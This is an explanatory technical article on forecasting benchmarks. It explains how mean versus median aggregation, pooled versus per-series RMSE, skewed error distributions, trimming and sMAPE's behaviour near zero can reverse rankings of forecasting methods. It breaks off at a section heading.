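# Mean and median errors in forecasting benchmarks: how outlier series distort RMSE and sMAPE comparisons

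## How a forecasting benchmark turns thousands of errors into one number

A forecasting benchmark is a fixed collection of data on which researchers compare methods of predicting future values. The data consist of time series, or series for short. Each series is a sequence of values over time, such as the monthly sales of one product. A dataset may hold a few dozen series or a hundred thousand. Each method forecasts all of them, and researchers then report one number for each method on each dataset, usually the mean or median of its errors on the individual series. On some datasets the mean and median differ by a factor of thousands, and the method with the lowest mean error may not have the lowest median error.

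Researchers measure a method's errors by withholding the end of each series, called the hold-out period. The method receives the values up to some date, the forecast origin, and predicts the next few. The number of steps it must predict is the forecast horizon. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, distinguish a fixed origin, which gives one hold-out period per series, from a rolling origin, which moves forward through the series and gives several. A rolling origin only adds more errors to average, so a fixed origin is enough to explain the arithmetic.

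The results usually go into a table with one row per dataset and one column per method. *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2021) has a set of such tables for 20 datasets and seven methods. One row covers NN5 Daily, 111 series of daily withdrawals from British cash machines, with a horizon of 56 days. Each method made 6,216 forecasts for that row. The table of mean absolute errors lists 3.72 for ETS and 4.41 for ARIMA. ETS (exponential smoothing) gives recent values more weight than old ones. ARIMA predicts from past values and past forecast errors, often after converting the series to period-to-period changes.

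### From single misses to per-series errors

The benchmark reduces 6,216 errors to 3.72 by averaging twice. It first averages over the forecast steps within each series to get a per-series error, then averages those errors across the series. *ModelRadar* (2025), a framework for evaluating forecasts, describes the plain average of per-series errors as the standard approach.

Write $y_{i,t}$ for the value of series $i$ at time $t$, $T$ for the forecast origin, $H$ for the horizon and $e_{i,h}$ for the miss at step $h$, that is, the actual value minus the forecast. The mean absolute error (MAE) of a method on series $i$ is the average size of its misses:

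$$\text{MAE}_i = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} |e_{i,h}|$$

The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the misses before averaging and takes the root afterwards, which gives large misses more weight:

$$\text{RMSE}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} e_{i,h}^2}$$

Both are in the units of the data, which causes trouble when the series differ in size. Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen (2023), in the textbook chapter *Error measures*, describe a retailer that sells tens of units of one product a month and thousands of another. Errors on the second product will typically be in the thousands too, so an average over both products reflects almost only the second, even if the first matters just as much to the business.

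One remedy is to divide each series' error by some yardstick from the same series. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, took as their yardstick the naive forecast, which simply repeats the last value. (The seasonal version repeats the value from one season ago.) Their mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the method's MAE by the average miss of the naive forecast on the series' own past:

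$$\text{MASE}_i = \frac{\text{MAE}_i}{Q_i}, \qquad Q_i = \frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=1}^{T-m} |y_{i,t+m} - y_{i,t}|$$

Here $m$ is the length of a season, or 1 for the plain naive forecast. A method can have a MASE above 1 and still beat the naive forecast over the same horizon. When $m$ is 1, the denominator comes from forecasts one step ahead, while the numerator often covers many steps, and the later ones are harder to forecast. Kolassa and colleagues cite a study of tourism data in which competitive methods had a MASE of 1.38 on monthly series and 2.28 on yearly ones.

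A relative error makes the fairer comparison. It divides the method's error by the error $E_i^{b}$ of a baseline method, often the naive forecast again, on the same hold-out period:

$$r_i = \frac{E_i}{E_i^{b}}$$

$E$ can stand for MAE, RMSE or any other error measure. A value below 1 means the method beat the baseline on that series. Many benchmarks also report the symmetric percentage error (sMAPE), which divides each error by the average size of the actual value and the forecast.

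### Three ways to average over series

With $N$ series there are now $N$ per-series errors, and researchers mostly choose among three summaries. The mean adds them up and divides by $N$. The median is the middle value once they stand in order of size. The geometric mean is the $N$th root of their product, or equivalently the exponential of the average logarithm:

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} E_i\right)^{1/N} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln E_i\right)$$

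Suppose a shop forecasts the sales of three products for the next two months. Candles sold 40, 45, 40, 45 and 40 units in the past five months, so the naive forecast would have missed by 5 each time. In the two hold-out months the shop sells 46 and 50 candles, but its method predicted 45 and 43, so it misses by 1 and 7. That gives an MAE of 4, an RMSE of $\sqrt{(1+49)/2} = 5$ and a MASE of 4/5 = 0.8. The naive forecast for both months is 40, which misses by 6 and 10, or 8 on average, so the relative error (using MAE) is 4/8 = 0.5. The shop calculates the same measures for kettles and batteries, but batteries sell by the tens of thousands.

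| Series | Misses | MAE | RMSE | Naive error, past | MASE | Naive error, hold-out | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candles | 1, 7 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Kettles | 2, 14 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 2.0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Batteries | 200, 1,400 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 0.5 | 800 | 1.0 |

Averaging down the columns gives:

| Summary over the three series | MAE | RMSE | MASE | Relative error |
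|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 270.7 | 338.3 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| Median | 8 | 10 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Geometric mean | 29.5 | 36.8 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The mean MAE of 270.7 is about a third of the battery error, since the other two products add little to it, and it doesn't represent any of the three products. The median of 8 is the kettle error, and it would stay at 8 even if the battery error were ten times as large. Scaling the errors brings the mean and median much closer together, but one MASE summary is still above 1 and the other below.

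The relative errors show why the geometric mean appeals to people who average ratios. The method halved the baseline's error on candles and doubled it on kettles, which is arguably a draw. The geometric mean is exactly 1 because, as the benchmark paper *fev-bench* (2025) notes, ratios of ½ and 2 cancel out. The arithmetic mean is 1.17, which makes the method look worse than the baseline. But Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a method with zero error on a single series gets a geometric mean of zero, however badly it does on all the others.

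### Mean RMSE and pooled RMSE

The number 338.3 in the table is a mean of per-series RMSEs. There is another way to get one RMSE for a dataset, which is to treat all misses on all series as one long list:

$$\text{RMSE}_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{NH}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{h=1}^{H} e_{i,h}^2}$$

For the shop this pooled RMSE is 577.4, or 71% higher, from exactly the same forecasts. With the MAE the distinction does not arise as long as every series has the same horizon, since an average of equal-sized averages is the overall average. With the RMSE it does, because a mean of roots is not the root of a mean. For equal horizons the two are related by

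$$\text{RMSE}_{\text{pooled}}^2 = (\text{mean of the RMSE}_i)^2 + \text{variance of the RMSE}_i$$

where the variance measures the spread of the per-series RMSEs. The pooled figure is therefore never the smaller one, and the gap widens as the series become more unequal.

Both versions are in use, and both are commonly called RMSE. The documentation of the forecasting software AutoGluon, *Forecasting Time Series*, gives the pooled formula, while Godahewa and colleagues compute an RMSE for each series and then take the mean and the median. Weather forecasters have also used both. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for global weather models, averages over time before taking the root, whereas its predecessor averaged afterward. Its developers compared the two and found an average difference of less than 2%. The identity implies a small difference if a model's error varies little from one date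 to the next, but the difference could be larger for a dataset that mixes candles and batteries.

A reader cannot always tell from the formula which version a paper reports. Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026), in *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, tested 11 methods on about 29,000 series from the M4 forecasting competition. They define the RMSE as the square root of the mean squared error (MSE) over all predictions, which is the pooled version, but their tables do not fit that definition. On data without preprocessing, ARIMA has an MSE of 1.94 million, whose root is about 1,393, but its listed RMSE is 618.42. The most likely explanation is that the table holds means of per-series RMSEs, since the researchers recorded every metric separately for each series.

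The difference is large enough to change the order of the methods. In the same tables, ETS has an MSE of 9.96 million, four and a half times the 2.21 million of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. But ETS has a slightly lower RMSE, 648.65 against 661.90. Taking a square root never changes which of two numbers is larger, so the RMSE values can't simply be the square roots of the MSE values.

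### Two meanings of "median"

So far "median" has meant the middle one of many per-series errors. Forecasters also use the word for the median of the possible future values of a single series. A forecaster can treat next month's candle sales, for example, as a range of outcomes with probabilities attached. The median is the value that sales are as likely to exceed as to fall short of.

This second median matters because it is the best forecast under absolute error. If a forecast is below the median, raising it by one unit reduces the error in more than half of the possible futures and increases it in fewer than half, so the expected absolute error keeps falling until the forecast reaches the median. Under squared error, the best forecast is instead the mean of the possible values. *What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) illustrates the difference with a skewed series in which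 most values are low and a few are very high. The mean of its future values is about 4.5 and the median about 2.5, so even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would need to know the error measure to choose the best forecast.

Kolassa and colleagues consider a product that rarely sells, with demand that averages 0.6 units per period and follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. The median demand is zero, so forecasting zero for every period minimises the expected absolute error, even though that forecast is useless for deciding how much to stock. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, warned more generally that averaging scores over forecasts can lead to "grossly misguided inferences" unless the error measure matches the quantity the forecaster is supposed to predict.

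An evaluation can use both medians or only one of them. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) uses the median of the predicted distribution as the forecast for each series, but reports the unweighted mean of the per-series errors. AutoGluon's labels can be misleading on this point, because when the user picks a measure such as MASE, the software puts the median forecast in a column named "mean".

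To get the "median MAE" in a results table, researchers compute an MAE for each series, sort the series by it and report the middle one, so the method did at least that well on half of the series. "Mean MAE" is the average of the same list. ("Mean error" alone sometimes refers to the average of signed misses, which measures bias.) MdAE can differ from median MAE. Botchkarev (2018), in *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics*, notes that "Md" usually stands for median, and Hewamalage and colleagues define the MdAE as the median of the individual absolute misses, without first averaging within each series. For the shop's six misses, the MdAE is 10.5 and the median MAE is 8.

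The Monash tables include both a mean and a median for every measure. One of their datasets, CIF 2016, comes from a forecasting competition and holds 72 monthly series from banking. Two of the methods scored as follows:

| CIF 2016 | ETS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| Mean MAE | 642,421 | 469,059 |
| Median MAE | 70.43 | 80.66 |

Of all the methods that Godahewa and colleagues ran on this dataset, ARIMA has the lowest mean error and ETS has the lowest median error. ETS's mean error is 37% higher than ARIMA's, while ARIMA's median error is about 15% higher than ETS's. Both comparisons use the same forecasts for the same 72 series, so which method ranks first depends on whether the errors are summarized by their mean or their median.

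## Why a few series can control the mean and leave the median unmoved

CIF 2016 is a real case in which the mean and the median rank two methods differently. Five invented series are enough to show how this happens:

| Series | Error of method A | Error of method B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 900 | +100 |
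| Mean | 202 | 182.8 | +19.2 |
| Median | 3 | 4 | −1 |

A has the smaller error on four of the five series and the lower median. B has the lower mean because A's error is 100 higher than B's on the fifth series and only 1 lower on each of the others. The fifth series makes up 99% of A's total error, but it is also where the methods differ least in relative terms. A's error is 11% higher than B's there and 20% to 50% lower on the other four. As with the shop's batteries, the size of the largest error does not affect the median.

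Suppose the fifth series is a factory's output in kilograms and someone converts it to tonnes. The two errors become 1 and 0.9, although the forecasts haven't changed. A now has a lower mean error than B (2.2 against 2.98) as well as a lower median (2 against 3). Any unit more than 25 times as large as a kilogram would reverse the ranking by mean. The statistician Chris Chatfield objected to this kind of comparison in a commentary published with Armstrong and Collopy's *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures* (1992), arguing that multiplying one series by a constant, for instance by converting sales from dollars to pounds, should not affect how the methods compare.

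Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared 25 methods on the monthly spending of 1,887 business customers of an online marketplace for repair technicians. They forecast each customer's spending from up to eight forecast origins. LightGBM, a method built from decision trees, had a smaller scaled error than the company's own method in 7,443 of 11,516 tests, and its mean and median scaled errors were also lower. But the company's method was significantly better on the pooled absolute errors, probably because those errors are in dollars, so the largest customers count most.

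### When the mean and the median disagree

For two methods on the same $N$ series, the difference between the means is the average of the per-series differences:

$$\bar{A} - \bar{B} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (A_i - B_i)$$

A therefore has the higher mean error whenever its losses add up to more than its gains, no matter how many series it wins. If A also has the lower median error, the result is a rank reversal.

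The condition is easier to judge in percentages. Let one series hold a share $w$ of B's total error. Suppose A's error is a fraction $g$ lower than B's on every other series and a fraction $l$ higher on that one. A then has the lower median, but it loses the mean if

$$l \cdot w > g\,(1-w)$$

If the large series accounts for 90% of the total error, A will have a higher mean error when its error on that series is 3.4% higher, even if its errors on all the others are 30% lower. If the share is only 10%, with the same improvement on the others, A's error on the large series would have to be more than 270% higher for A to have a higher mean error.

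### How quickly the effect grows with skewness

In a larger dataset, the errors are usually spread over a wide range, rather than similar for every series but one. A common model for such data is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the errors follow a bell curve. It is a natural first guess because a series' error is roughly a product of several factors, such as the size of the series and how erratic it is. The logarithm of the error is then roughly the sum of the factors' logarithms, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve.

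Let $m$ be the median error and $s$ the standard deviation of the errors' natural logarithms. About two thirds of the series have errors within a factor of $e^s$ of $m$. That factor is 2.7 for $s = 1$ and 7.4 for $s = 2$. The mean exceeds the median because a step up on the log scale adds more to the error than an equal step down subtracts. An error is as likely to be ten times the median as a tenth of it, but the average of $10m$ and $0.1m$ is $5.05m$.

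To get the exact ratio, write each error as $m e^{sZ}$, where $Z$ follows the standard bell curve, and average over $Z$:

$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = \int e^{sx}\,\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dx = e^{s^2/2}\int \frac{e^{-(x-s)^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dx = e^{s^2/2}$$

The same formula gives the pooled RMSE. Squaring the errors doubles their logarithms, so the squared errors are also lognormal, with median $m^2$ and log standard deviation $2s$. Their mean is $m^2 e^{2s^2}$. The pooled RMSE is the square root of that mean, $m e^{s^2}$, which is $e^{s^2}$ times the median per-series RMSE.

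The last integral in the derivation also gives the share of the total error that the worst series hold. Its integrand is a bell curve centred on $s$ instead of zero, so weighting each series by its error shifts the whole distribution to the right by $s$. The top fraction $p$ of series lies above some point $z$ on the original curve (2.33 for the top 1%). Its share of the total error is

$$\Phi(s - z)$$

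where $\Phi(x)$ is the part of the standard bell curve below $x$. Economists use the same result to describe inequality of incomes. *Bayesian approach to Lorenz curve using time series grouped data* (2019) gives it for the poorest part of a population, which holds $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q) - s)$ of all income if it makes up a fraction $q$ of the people. For squared errors, $2s$ takes the place of $s$.

| $s$ | Mean ÷ median | Pooled RMSE ÷ median | Top 1% of series, share of absolute error | Top 1% of series, share of squared error |
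|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.28 | 3% | 9% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 9% | 37% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 54.6 | 37% | 95% |
| 3 | 90.0 | 8,103 | 75% | 99.99% |

In a dataset of 1,000 series with $s = 2$, about ten series would account for 37% of the absolute error and 95% of the squared error, so a comparison of pooled RMSE would depend almost entirely on those ten.

Two methods can also differ in $s$, for example if one does better on easy series and worse on hard ones. Method A then has the lower median and the higher mean if

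$$m_A < m_B \quad\text{and}\quad s_A^2 - s_B^2 > 2\ln\frac{m_B}{m_A}$$

Suppose method A's median error is 10% lower than method B's. If $s_B$ is 1, A has the higher mean error once $s_A$ exceeds 1.10. If $s_B$ is 2, the threshold is 2.05 for the mean and 2.03 for the pooled RMSE. The more skewed the errors are, the smaller the difference in $s$ needed to reverse the methods' ranking on these two measures.

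### Large units, hard series and failed forecasts

A huge error can come from large units, from a series that is hard to forecast, or from a failed forecast or faulty data. The naive forecast's errors on the same series help to distinguish these cases. In the table below, A's error on the fifth series is always 1,000:

| What happened on the series | Naive error, past | Naive error, hold-out | A's MASE | A's relative error |
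|---|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers are large | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| The values jumped in the hold-out period | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |
| A's forecast failed | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

When a series has large errors only because its values are large, the naive forecast's errors are just as large, and either kind of scaling removes the problem. In the lognormal model, if the size of a series is independent of how hard it is to forecast, the variances of the two on the log scale add up to $s^2$. If $s = 2$ and size accounts for 3 of the total variance of 4, scaling leaves $s = 1$ and reduces the ratio of mean to median from 7.4 to 1.65. But Hewamalage and colleagues accept unscaled errors where the scale is meaningful, for instance when a business cares most about its largest products.

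If the series instead jumps after the forecast origin, MASE remains at 100 because it scales the error using the calm period before the jump. The relative error is 1 because the naive forecast missed the jump too. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, proposed a relative absolute error partly for this reason, but noted that the ratio becomes extremely large when the naive forecast is almost exactly right.

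The error on such a hard series is real and shows how badly forecasts can go wrong, but it is weak evidence about which method is better. If nobody could have foreseen the jump, the difference between B's miss of 900 and A's of 1,000 is mostly luck. Deleting the series still isn't safe. Stephen Taylor, a finance researcher whose commentary appeared alongside Chatfield's in *Generalization and Communication Issues*, thought others in the field would consider it dubious to exclude outliers. Taylor called dramatic changes in market prices "a real phenomenon having important practical consequences".

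When only A's forecast fails, both ratios are 100, as they should be, because the method caused the failure and anyone who uses it runs the same risk. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that DQN, an algorithm that learns by trial and error, occasionally failed catastrophically in nearly every environment the researchers tried. In a simulated moon landing, some of the trained programs flew off and collected enormous penalties until time ran out. Dropping those runs as outliers would have hidden the algorithm's main shortcoming.

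If a method returns no forecast because it crashes or runs out of time, *fev-bench* gives it the error of the seasonal naive forecast. This keeps the table complete, but a method that crashes can then score better than one that returns a very inaccurate forecast.

Faulty data are harder to spot. Armstrong and Collopy mention recording mistakes as one reason a single series may dominate a comparison. A mistyped value in the hold-out period looks like a jump because every method misses it, and an analyst can tell the two apart only by inspecting the series. If the bad value is at the forecast origin, the naive forecast repeats it and misses badly, so any method that ignores it gets a misleadingly low relative error. In either case, the remedy is to correct the series or remove it for all methods.

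### What the median leaves out

Critics of the M4 forecasting competition argued that medians would be a sounder basis for ranking than average scores because the error distributions were asymmetric. *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies* (2022) added a table of medians for that reason, although medians also have faults.

The median does not depend on the size of the errors in the worse half of the series. In the five-series example, A could have errors of a million on the fourth and fifth series and still have a median of 3. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out the same problem in benchmarks for learning programs in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*: a program can score zero on nearly half the tasks without any effect on its median. The median can also hide improvements. Armstrong and Collopy found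 medians of little value when developing rules for choosing forecasts, because the medians responded so weakly to changes.

Medians can also contradict a direct comparison of two methods:

| Series | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| Median | 5 | 4 | −1 |

A wins two of the three series, and the median of the paired differences is −1, in A's favour. But A has the higher median error, because both medians come from series 2, the only one B wins. In a larger dataset, the two medians would usually come from different series, so the comparison would be between A's error on one series and B's error on another. Means can't produce this contradiction, because the difference between two means equals the mean of the differences.

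Changing the unit of one series can also reverse a ranking by medians. In the same three-series example, if series 2 is measured in a unit a tenth of the size, its errors become 50 for A and 40 for B. The medians are then 6 for A and 7 for B, so A wins. The median limits the effect of a few extreme errors, but it does not make errors in different units comparable.

Paired comparisons are safer in this respect because, with an odd number of series and no ties, the sign of the median difference depends only on which method wins more series, whatever the units. A related approach is to rank the methods on each test and average the ranks. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) tried this as a way of choosing a model, since one large error in a single test period can distort an average error. It also warned that ranks may amplify small errors, because a tiny win counts as much as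 a win by a factor of ten. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* makes the related objection that rankings don't show how large the errors are. Hewamalage and colleagues observe that a method that is slightly better on every series but one, and disastrous on that one, would come first.

With three or more methods, counting wins may not rank them. For example, suppose the errors on three series are 1, 2, 3 for A, 2, 3, 1 for B, and 3, 1, 2 for C. A beats B on two series, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. All three methods have a mean and a median error of 2.

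### Breakdown point, sampling error and trimmed means

Statisticians measure a summary's resistance to bad values by its breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that can push it to any size at all. For the mean of $N$ errors it is $1/N$, since one value is enough, and for the median it is about one half. Smaller shares of bad values can still move the median. If the errors are lognormal with $s = 2$ and a method fails completely on a further 10% of the series, the median rises to what was previously the 56th percentile, about a third higher.

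The median's high breakdown point helps if the extreme errors come from faulty data. If they come from the forecasting method itself, it can fail on almost half of the series without the size of those failures affecting its median error.

Resistance to bad values is also different from precision. The series in a benchmark are a sample, and another sample would have given other numbers. For lognormal errors, the standard errors of the two summaries, as fractions of their true values, are

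$$\text{mean: } \sqrt{\frac{e^{s^2}-1}{N}} \qquad\qquad \text{median: } s\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2N}} \ \text{ (approximately)}$$

With 100 series and $s = 2$, the relative standard error is 73% for the mean and 25% for the median. With $s = 0.5$, the mean is slightly more precise, at 5.3% against 6.3%. The two are equally precise when $s$ is about 0.92. Comparing two methods on the same series cancels some of this variation.

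The figure for the mean understates the difficulty when the errors are very skewed. Setting $z = s$ in the share formula gives $\Phi(0) = 1/2$, so half of the total error comes from series more than $s$ standard deviations above the median on the log scale. About one series in 44 is that far out when $s = 2$, and one in 740 when $s = 3$. With $s = 3$, a benchmark of 100 series has only a 13% chance of containing such a series, so its mean error will usually be too low and occasionally far too high.

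The median can also be imprecise. Agarwal and colleagues ran five learning algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari video games and calculated how much the results would have varied with fewer runs. Researchers would need about 100 runs to show reliably that one algorithm's median score was 10% better than another's, but most studies had used three to ten. With 26 games, the median is the average of the 13th and 14th scores and uses only the ranks of the others. The noise came from repeated runs on the same games, so these numbers do not carry over to forecasting.

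They proposed the interquartile mean as a compromise. It drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, and it varied much less from one set of runs to another. It is a trimmed mean, which leaves out a fixed share of the values at each end. That share, here 25%, is also its breakdown point. Armstrong and Collopy describe the median as an extreme form of trimming.

Even light trimming has a large effect on the mean of skewed errors. With $s = 2$, the mean is 7.4 times the median. Dropping 1% of the series at each end reduces the ratio to 4.7, and dropping 5% reduces it to 3.0. The interquartile mean, which drops 25% at each end, is only 1.3 times the median. A trimmed mean therefore depends heavily on how much one trims, and it doesn't estimate the average error that a user of the method would face.

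Trimming each method's errors separately also causes a problem, because it may remove different series for different methods. If method A fails on one series and method B does not, trimming removes A's failure from its average but only an ordinary error from B's.

Winsorising keeps every series but pulls extreme errors back to a limit. Armstrong and Collopy replaced relative errors below 0.01 with 0.01 and those above 10 with 10, and acknowledged that the proper limits are open to question. *fev-bench* and *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasts that take planned interventions into account, set the upper limit at 100. The choice of limit can decide the ranking. In the five-series example, A wins on the mean if the upper limit is 900 and loses if it is 910. Hewamalage and colleagues object that a winsorised average is a biased version of the mean or median. However, a winsorised error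 still contributes to the average, whereas trimming may remove it. Benchmarks that average relative errors often combine an upper limit with a geometric mean, which further reduces the influence of large values.

These calculations take $s$ as given, but for a real benchmark it has to be estimated from data. If the errors were exactly lognormal, $s$ would equal $\sqrt{2\ln(\text{mean}/\text{median})}$, which can be computed from a published mean and median. In the study by Islam and Mohammed, LightGBM's mean scaled error is 1.58 times its median, which gives an $s$ of about 0.96. On CIF 2016, the mean MAE of ETS is about 9,100 times the median, which would give an $s$ of 4.3. At that value, half of the total error would come from about one series in 100,000, but CIF 2016 has only 72 series, so the formula is of little use there.

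## Why sMAPE misbehaves when values are near zero

Forecasters can keep the largest series from dominating an average by expressing each miss as a percentage. A miss of 10 candles on sales of 100 then counts as much as a miss of 1,000 batteries on sales of 10,000. According to Kreinovich, Nguyen and Ouncharoen, in *How to Estimate Forecasting Quality*, this was why forecasting competitions moved away from squared errors: a few series with the largest values had almost completely determined the results. Many competitions then adopted the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or sMAPE. If $f_{i,h}$ is the forecast for series $i$ at step $h$, then

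$$\text{sMAPE}_i = \frac{100\%}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{|y_{i,T+h} - f_{i,h}|}{\left(|y_{i,T+h}| + |f_{i,h}|\right)/2}$$

In sMAPE, an error of a given size counts more when the actual value and the forecast are smaller, so the series with the smallest values can dominate the average.

### How the formula changed

The older mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each absolute error by the actual value alone, so it is undefined when the actual value is zero. It is also asymmetric. In 1993 the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis gave the example of an actual value of 150 and a forecast of 100, which is an error of 33%. If the two numbers are swapped, the error is 50%. For positive data, a forecast of zero has an error of 100%, while a forecast that is too high can have an error of any size, so MAPE favours low forecasts. sMAPE divides by the average of the actual and forecast values,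 which gives 40% for both versions of Makridakis's example.

The statistician Rob Hyndman traced the history of this idea in a blog post, Hyndsight's *Errors on percentage errors*. J. Scott Armstrong proposed it in 1985 as the "adjusted MAPE". Makridakis published almost the same measure in 1993 under the name symmetric MAPE, without crediting Armstrong, and then used it with Michèle Hibon in their report on the M3 forecasting competition in 2000. The published formulas differ in where they take absolute values, which matters as soon as a number is negative:

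| Version | Miss divided by | Possible scores | Score for actual 10, forecast −12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, 1985 | $(y+f)/2$ | any number | −2,200% |
| Flores, 1986 | $y+f$ | any number | −1,100% |
| Makridakis, 1993 | $\lvert y+f\rvert/2$ | 0 upwards, no limit | 2,200% |
| M3 competition, 2000 | $(y+f)/2$ | any number | −2,200% |
| Chen and Yang, 2004 | $(\lvert y\rvert+\lvert f\rvert)/2$ | 0 to 200% | 200% |

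With the M3 formula, a forecast with the wrong sign can get a large negative score and so improve a method's average. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* pointed out that this supposedly absolute error can be negative. Armstrong thought his measure ranged from 0 to 200%, and Makridakis and Hibon gave a range of −200% to 200%, but Hyndman later showed that neither version has any limits. All the M3 data were positive, but some forecasts were not, so the choice of formula affected the results. Hyndman could not reproduce the published M3 scores with any of the definitions.

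Most researchers now use the last version in the table, as do the examples below, but definitions still vary. *SMAPE*, a page on the software library permetrics, calls the measure "notorious" for its conflicting definitions and offers four variants. *SynTSBench* (2025), a benchmark built from synthetic series, says sMAPE divides by the average of the two values and lies between 0% and 100%, but that range comes from dividing by their sum. Dividing by the average gives a maximum of 200%.

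### Scores at and around zero

| Actual | Forecast | Miss | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 10 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 150 | 50 | 40% |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 66.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 66.7% |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 200% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200% |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

When the actual value is zero, the absolute error equals the size of the forecast and the denominator is half that size, so any nonzero forecast scores 200%. A forecast of 0.001 scores as badly as one of 1,000. The score is also 200% when the forecast is zero and the actual value is not.

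sMAPE is also 200% whenever the forecast and the actual value have opposite signs, because the distance between a negative and a positive number is the sum of their sizes. This matters for data such as monthly changes. *Forecasting Labor Markets with LSTNet* (2025) evaluates forecasts of changes in employment, which often oscillate around zero, and prefers sMAPE to MAPE partly because its 200% limit makes industries comparable. But a forecast with the wrong sign gets the maximum score whether it predicted a loss of ten jobs when the industry gained ten, or a loss of ten thousand when the industry gained ten thousand.

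When values are just above zero, sMAPE is defined but very sensitive to small errors. *Lost in Serialization* (2025), a study of how language models reason about networks, gives the example of an actual value of 0.1 and a prediction of 0.2. The error is only 0.1, but sMAPE is 66.7%, the same as for a forecast of 50 when the actual value is 100.

### Symmetric in ratios, lopsided in units

For positive values, the score depends only on the ratio $r$ of the forecast to the actual value:

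$$\text{sMAPE} = 200\% \times \frac{|r-1|}{r+1}$$

Replacing $r$ by $1/r$ leaves the score unchanged. A forecast of double the actual value and a forecast of half of it both score 66.7%, and a forecast ten times too high scores the same 163.6% as one ten times too low. The measure is symmetric in this sense but not in the one most people would expect, which is that equal misses above and below the actual value score the same. *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE* (Goodwin and Lawton, 1999) showed that sMAPE treats positive and negative errors very differently, particularly large ones. If the actual value is 100, a forecast 10 too low scores 10.5% and one 10 too high scores 9.5%, which hardly matters. A forecast 50 too low scores 66.7%, and one 50 too high scores 40%.

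They also found that a larger error can get a lower score. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 199 is off by 99 and scores 66.2%, slightly better than the 66.7% for a forecast of 50, which is off by only 50. With Makridakis's 1993 formula, this can happen even when both forecasts are on the same side of the actual value. For the same actual value, a forecast of −110 scores 4,200%, but a forecast of −300 scores only 400%.

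While MAPE favours low forecasts, sMAPE may favour slightly high ones. Hewamalage and colleagues note that this could suit a business for which underestimates cost more than overestimates. Hyndman did not find the long dispute over symmetry particularly useful, since the right penalty depends on the problem. The asymmetry is also modest compared with the distortion at zero, where the score does not depend on the size of the error.

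### How small series dominate a capped average

One failed forecast can dominate a mean RMSE, whereas one series out of 1,000 can add at most 0.2 percentage points to a mean sMAPE. But a dataset may contain many series with values near zero, and their sMAPE scores are often close to the maximum.

Suppose a method has an sMAPE of 5% on nine series and 200% on a tenth, whose values are near zero. Its median sMAPE is 5%, but its mean is 24.5% because the tenth series contributes 82% of the total. In a larger dataset with the same two error levels, near-zero series would contribute half of the total even if they were only one series in 41.

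They can also reverse a ranking. In the next table, the actual value of the tenth series is 0.1. Method A forecasts 0 and method B forecasts 0.2, so both miss by exactly 0.1:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of nine ordinary series | 5% | 10% |
| Near-zero series | 200% | 66.7% |
| Mean | 24.5% | 15.7% |
| Median | 5% | 10% |

A is twice as accurate as B on nine series, and their errors on the tenth are the same size in units, yet B has the lower mean sMAPE. Without the tenth series, A's mean would be 5% and B's would be 10%. In the RMSE examples, by contrast, the methods' errors differed by many units on the series that reversed the ranking.

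Taking the median over series helps in this example because only one series is near zero. It doesn't help if every series has some values near zero, as with road traffic at night or rainfall in the dry season. Those few hours or months raise the error of every series, and therefore the median.

### What to do with zeros

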